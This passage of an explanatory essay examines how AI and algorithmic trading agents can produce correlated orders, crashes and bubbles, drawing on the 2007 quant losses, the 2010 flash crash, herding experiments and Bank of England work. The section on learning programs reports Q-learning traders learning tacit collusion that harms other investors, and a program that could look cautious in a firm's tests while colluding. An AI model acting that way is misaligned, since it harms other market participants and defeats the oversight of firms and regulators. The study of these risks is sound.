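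Firms' orders can also become correlated when they use the same vendor. Suppose half of the 50 firms rent one vendor's forecasting model, the orders of any two of them have a correlation of 0.6, and all other pairs are uncorrelated. Typical swings in total flow are then almost three times as large as they would be without the shared model. The vendor can also change all 25 firms' forecasts on the same morning by releasing an update. A firm's contract may require the vendor to give notice of the update, but the firm is less likely to learn from it how many competitors will receive the same update.

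Finally, firms may have similar risk limits. Suppose fifty funds each bought one million of the manufacturer's shares at $50, and each has a limit that requires it to sell if the price falls to $45. Each fund expects the limit to cap its loss at $5 million. But if every million shares sold lowers the price by ten cents, their combined sales push it from $45 to $40. The funds sell at an average of $42.50 and lose $7.5 million each, $2.5 million more than the limit was supposed to allow.

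Spreading out the limits helps only if the gaps are wide enough. If ten funds sell at $45, ten at $44 and so on down to $41, each group lowers the price by a dollar and triggers the next, so the price still reaches $40. With gaps of $2, the first ten funds lower the price to $44 and the selling stops there. A fund can't tell which case it is in without knowing the others' limits.

### August 2007

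In the second week of August 2007, several American funds that picked shares with quantitative models lost heavily, although the broad market was fairly calm at first. One Goldman Sachs fund lost about 30% in a week. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT tried to reconstruct the cause by simulating a simple strategy of buying shares that had just done badly and short-selling those that had just done well.

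The strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Its selling lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares those funds had sold short. The other funds lost money, reached their own risk limits and had to sell too. This explanation fits the price movements, but Khandani and Lo inferred it from simulated returns and didn't identify the first seller.

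Competition had also made the funds more fragile. In the simulation, the strategy's average daily return before costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. To keep earning as much, funds had to borrow more. A fund that held $4 of shares and had sold another $4 short for every $1 of its own money would have lost about 25% by Thursday evening. Friday's rebound would have cut that loss to about 7% if the fund had kept its positions, but only to 16% if it had halved them on Thursday evening.

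Nobody knew on Thursday that prices would rebound the next day, and lenders could force a fund to sell regardless of what its manager thought. Still, the episode shows that firms can trade alike without sharing software or consulting one another, and that human control doesn't prevent this, since people set the risk limits and could decide to cut positions. It is weaker evidence on whether AI would do worse, because the funds mostly used simple, well-known signals, whereas today's models can use many more. If the models find different signals, the funds will have less in common. But if they all end up relying on momentum, obscured among two hundred inputs, the funds will have just as much in common and be less aware of it.

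### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash took only minutes, so risk committees had no time to meet. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, according to a joint report that September by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

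High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling program responded to the higher trading volume by selling faster, although few new buyers had arrived. It finished in about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount.

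At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and the futures price began to recover. Individual shares were still in trouble, and some traded at a penny. Many firms' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving so fast. Staff then had to decide whether to resume, and some firms stayed out of the market. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but if 15 of 20 firms that normally buy near the current price withdraw together, the same amount of selling can push the price about four times as far.

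The cause of the crash is still disputed. American prosecutors later blamed part of it on a British trader's spoofing. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found that high-frequency traders' trading pattern didn't change when prices fell, so their programs seem to have contributed to the crash while trading as usual.

The programs in the 2010 crash followed rules their designers had chosen, so the crash is evidence about speed and feedback between programs, not about learned models or language models. A price limit on the original order would have slowed or stopped the selling, so one firm's controls could have helped much more than they could have in August 2007. Most language-model agents are too slow to pass contracts back and forth within seconds, but they could still start such a crash by choosing to sell and handing large orders to execution algorithms.

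### Programs that learn to collude

Correlated orders can hurt the firms that place them, but learning programs may also coordinate in ways that benefit their owners at other investors' expense. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji showed how this can happen in a simulated market where several traders know more than others about an asset's value. Each trader uses Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning in which a program records how well each action has worked in each situation. The program usually chooses the action with the best record but sometimes tries others. The programs can't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

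Traders can earn more if they all hold back than if they compete. Suppose, to simplify, that two traders know a share is worth $1 more than its price, and every 100,000 shares bought raise the price by ten cents. If they compete, each buys about 333,000 shares and earns about $111,000. If each holds back and buys 250,000, each earns $125,000. But a trader who expects the other to hold back can buy 375,000 and earn about $141,000.

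A trader who cheats gains about $16,000 once, but then loses $14,000 in each later round in which the other trader responds by competing, so two such rounds are enough to deter cheating. In the simulations, the programs learned similar strategies. They traded cautiously until the price moved more than cautious trading would explain, then traded aggressively for a while. This worked when there was little random trading, because the price then revealed who had bought too much.

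When random trading was heavy, the programs still earned more than competing traders would, but because of a flaw in how they learned. An aggressive order sometimes loses money by bad luck. A program that then gives the order a low score may never try it again, and so never learn that it is profitable on average. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and earn more. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this mechanism artificial stupidity and the previous one artificial intelligence. In both cases, prices reflected less of what the informed traders knew, and other investors found it harder to trade cheaply.

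The programs needed a very large number of rounds to learn this strategy, in a market whose rules never changed. Real markets change and new competitors arrive, so a program trading in one might never learn it. But a firm could train its program in a similar simulator before using it. In the firm's tests, the program would then look profitable and cautious, and it would break no limits. Competition authorities would also struggle with such a case, because cartel law normally requires an agreement or at least some contact between firms.

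### Whether language models herd

Experiments on language models give a more favourable picture, at least at first. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) ran classic herding experiments on the models, including one that other economists had run with financial professionals. Herding in these experiments means ignoring one's own information to follow the market, which is narrower than trading in the same direction as others.

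Suppose a share will be worth either $100 or nothing, with equal odds, and each trader gets a private tip about which it will be that is right 70% of the time. After two traders whose tips say $100 have bought, a fair price is about $84.50. A third trader whose tip says the share will be worthless should value it at only $70, because her tip cancels one of the first two, so she should sell. If she buys because the others did, she is herding and making a mistake.

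The language models relied mainly on their own information and made more rational decisions than people had. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI-powered advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. But explicitly telling the models to maximise profit could make them herd when herding was profitable. In the example, herding would be profitable if the price had risen only to $60. The third trader should then buy despite her bad tip, because two good tips and one bad one still make the share worth $70. A fund would surely tell its agent to maximise profit, so the results with that instruction may be closer to real use.

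The experiment also gives each trader a different tip. In a real market, fifty agents might read the same headline with the same model and all decide to sell. None would be following the others, so this wouldn't be herding as the experiment defines it, but their orders would be highly correlated. Replacing people with such agents could reduce herding in that sense while increasing ρ.

Henning, Camerer and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence when they put language models into a trading game in which people often create bubbles. The models kept prices close to the asset's true value and produced only weak bubbles, but their strategies varied less than people's. That similarity does no harm while the models are right about the value, but if they are all wrong, fewer traders are left to trade against them.

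Bubbles are more likely when a trader's profit depends on what others expect. Suppose a share pays a $3 dividend every year and investors want a 5% return, so it is worth $60. If investors on average expect a price of $70 next year, they will pay (70 + 3)/1.05, or about $69.50, today. A trader who sells because the share is worth only $60 can lose money while the others stay optimistic. In simulated markets that mix several language models, bubbles have formed even when only a minority of the models tended to produce them on their own. More advanced models adapted to the others' behaviour, which raised their profits but sometimes made prices more volatile.

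The outcome also depends on the type of AI. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to take their money out of a mutual fund. If many leave, the fund has to sell assets cheaply and those who stay bear much of the cost, so investors have a reason to leave if they expect others to. Q-learning investors coordinated well, but withdrew too much when the fund's assets might default. Language-model investors understood the structure of the problem but held more varied beliefs about what the others would do, which made the outcome harder to predict. Varied beliefs may prevent mass withdrawals, but they can also keep investors from coordinating on staying when that would be best for everyone.

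Together, these experiments are evidence against the claim that AI traders inevitably herd. They don't show how similarly real agents would trade, because that depends on prompts, data and risk limits that firms keep secret.

### The Bank of England's simulations

The Bank of England has worried about correlated AI trading for several years. Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, discussed trading programs based on neural networks in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* According to a summary by the news service FIN, he feared that they could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and that their incentives could conflict with the public good. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall has since warned of collusion and of a threat to liquidity, the ability to trade without moving the price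 much.

Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests specifically for AI, and accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that the Bank was working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out when AI trading agents might herd and make a crisis worse. The letter describes research on simulation methods, a much earlier stage than testing the agents firms actually use, although the Reuters headline, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, could suggest that such testing was under way.

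Project Logos, the joint project with the BIS that began two months later, compares language-model portfolio managers with managers that follow simple rules, under controlled conditions. Rule-based managers can also all sell at once, so the comparison helps show what the language model adds. According to a BIS outline, the project also aims to find what drives correlated behaviour, see whether the agents amplify stress, and explore ways to change what they do. The partners plan to produce a proof of concept and a report.

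Logos doesn't appear to have published results on this question by late November 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), an account of the Bank's latest stability assessment, described Logos as still examining it. The Financial Policy Committee judged that important financial functions made only limited use of agents so far. It also warned that agents could amplify volatility even when each worked as intended, and wanted safeguards to develop as agents gained authority. That warning is based on reasoning and other people's experiments, not yet on findings from Logos.

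The most useful result would be a range for the correlation ρ under different conditions, such as agents with the same model but different instructions, or different models with the same loss limit. If the agents with different models turned out to be more correlated, requiring firms to use different AI models would do little good. But simulated agents with researchers' prompts might behave very differently from a hedge fund's agents.

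Breeden has suggested building public policy aims into agents' objectives. The fifty-fund example shows why firms might not do this voluntarily. If all fifty hold at $45, each has lost $5 million on paper. If 49 sell and one holds, the holder loses almost $10 million, while the sellers lose about $7.5 million each. A fund that expects the others to hold has no need to sell, but one that expects them to sell does better by selling too. A fund would therefore want to instruct its agent to hold only if it believed its competitors' agents had the same instruction, which is a reason for a regulator to set it.

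### What a firm can test, and what people can do

A backtest replays prices from years when few competitors used the same model, so it can't show how the model will do once many of them adopt it. If a fund gives an agent a small live account, say $40 million, and the agent trades for a year without trouble, the fund learns about that agent's errors and trading costs, but not about what happens when fifty such agents need to sell at the same time. The fund could simulate fifty copies of its own agent, but it would still have to guess what other firms use.

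The firm can still plan for a crowded exit. It can ask its vendor how many clients use the model and how much money they trade with it, compare its returns with those of well-known strategies, and assume in its stress tests that others will sell the same shares first. In the example, that assumption means planning for a loss of $7.5 million instead of $5 million. Borrowing less is probably the best protection, because it makes the fund less likely to be forced to sell during the rush.

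Managers who override their agents can reduce a sell-off or make it worse. Suppose 30 of the fifty agents each want to sell a million shares and the other 20 each want to buy a million, for net sales of 10 million shares. If frightened managers stop only the buyers, net sales triple to 30 million, whereas if they stop only the sellers, buy orders for 20 million shares remain and the price rises. Managers watching a sudden fall usually can't tell whether it comes from bad news or forced selling, and they have all seen the same headlines. Their decisions may therefore be as correlated as their agents' orders were.

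Even if Breeden is right that people can't approve every action, they may still calm a market when they have time and money. A manager with little debt who knows the manufacturer's business is sound can buy at $40 from funds forced to sell. She is much less likely to buy if her firm has already hit its loss limit or if she has only two minutes to decide.

Pausing the whole market gives everyone time without relying on fifty managers to make the same choice. The five-second pause in 2010 seems to have worked, and the market-wide guardrails that Breeden suggested could include similar pauses. But badly chosen pauses can backfire. In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The circuit breakers closed the market on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended them. Investors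 who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell before the next threshold, and an agent told to avoid getting stuck with a position might learn to do the same.
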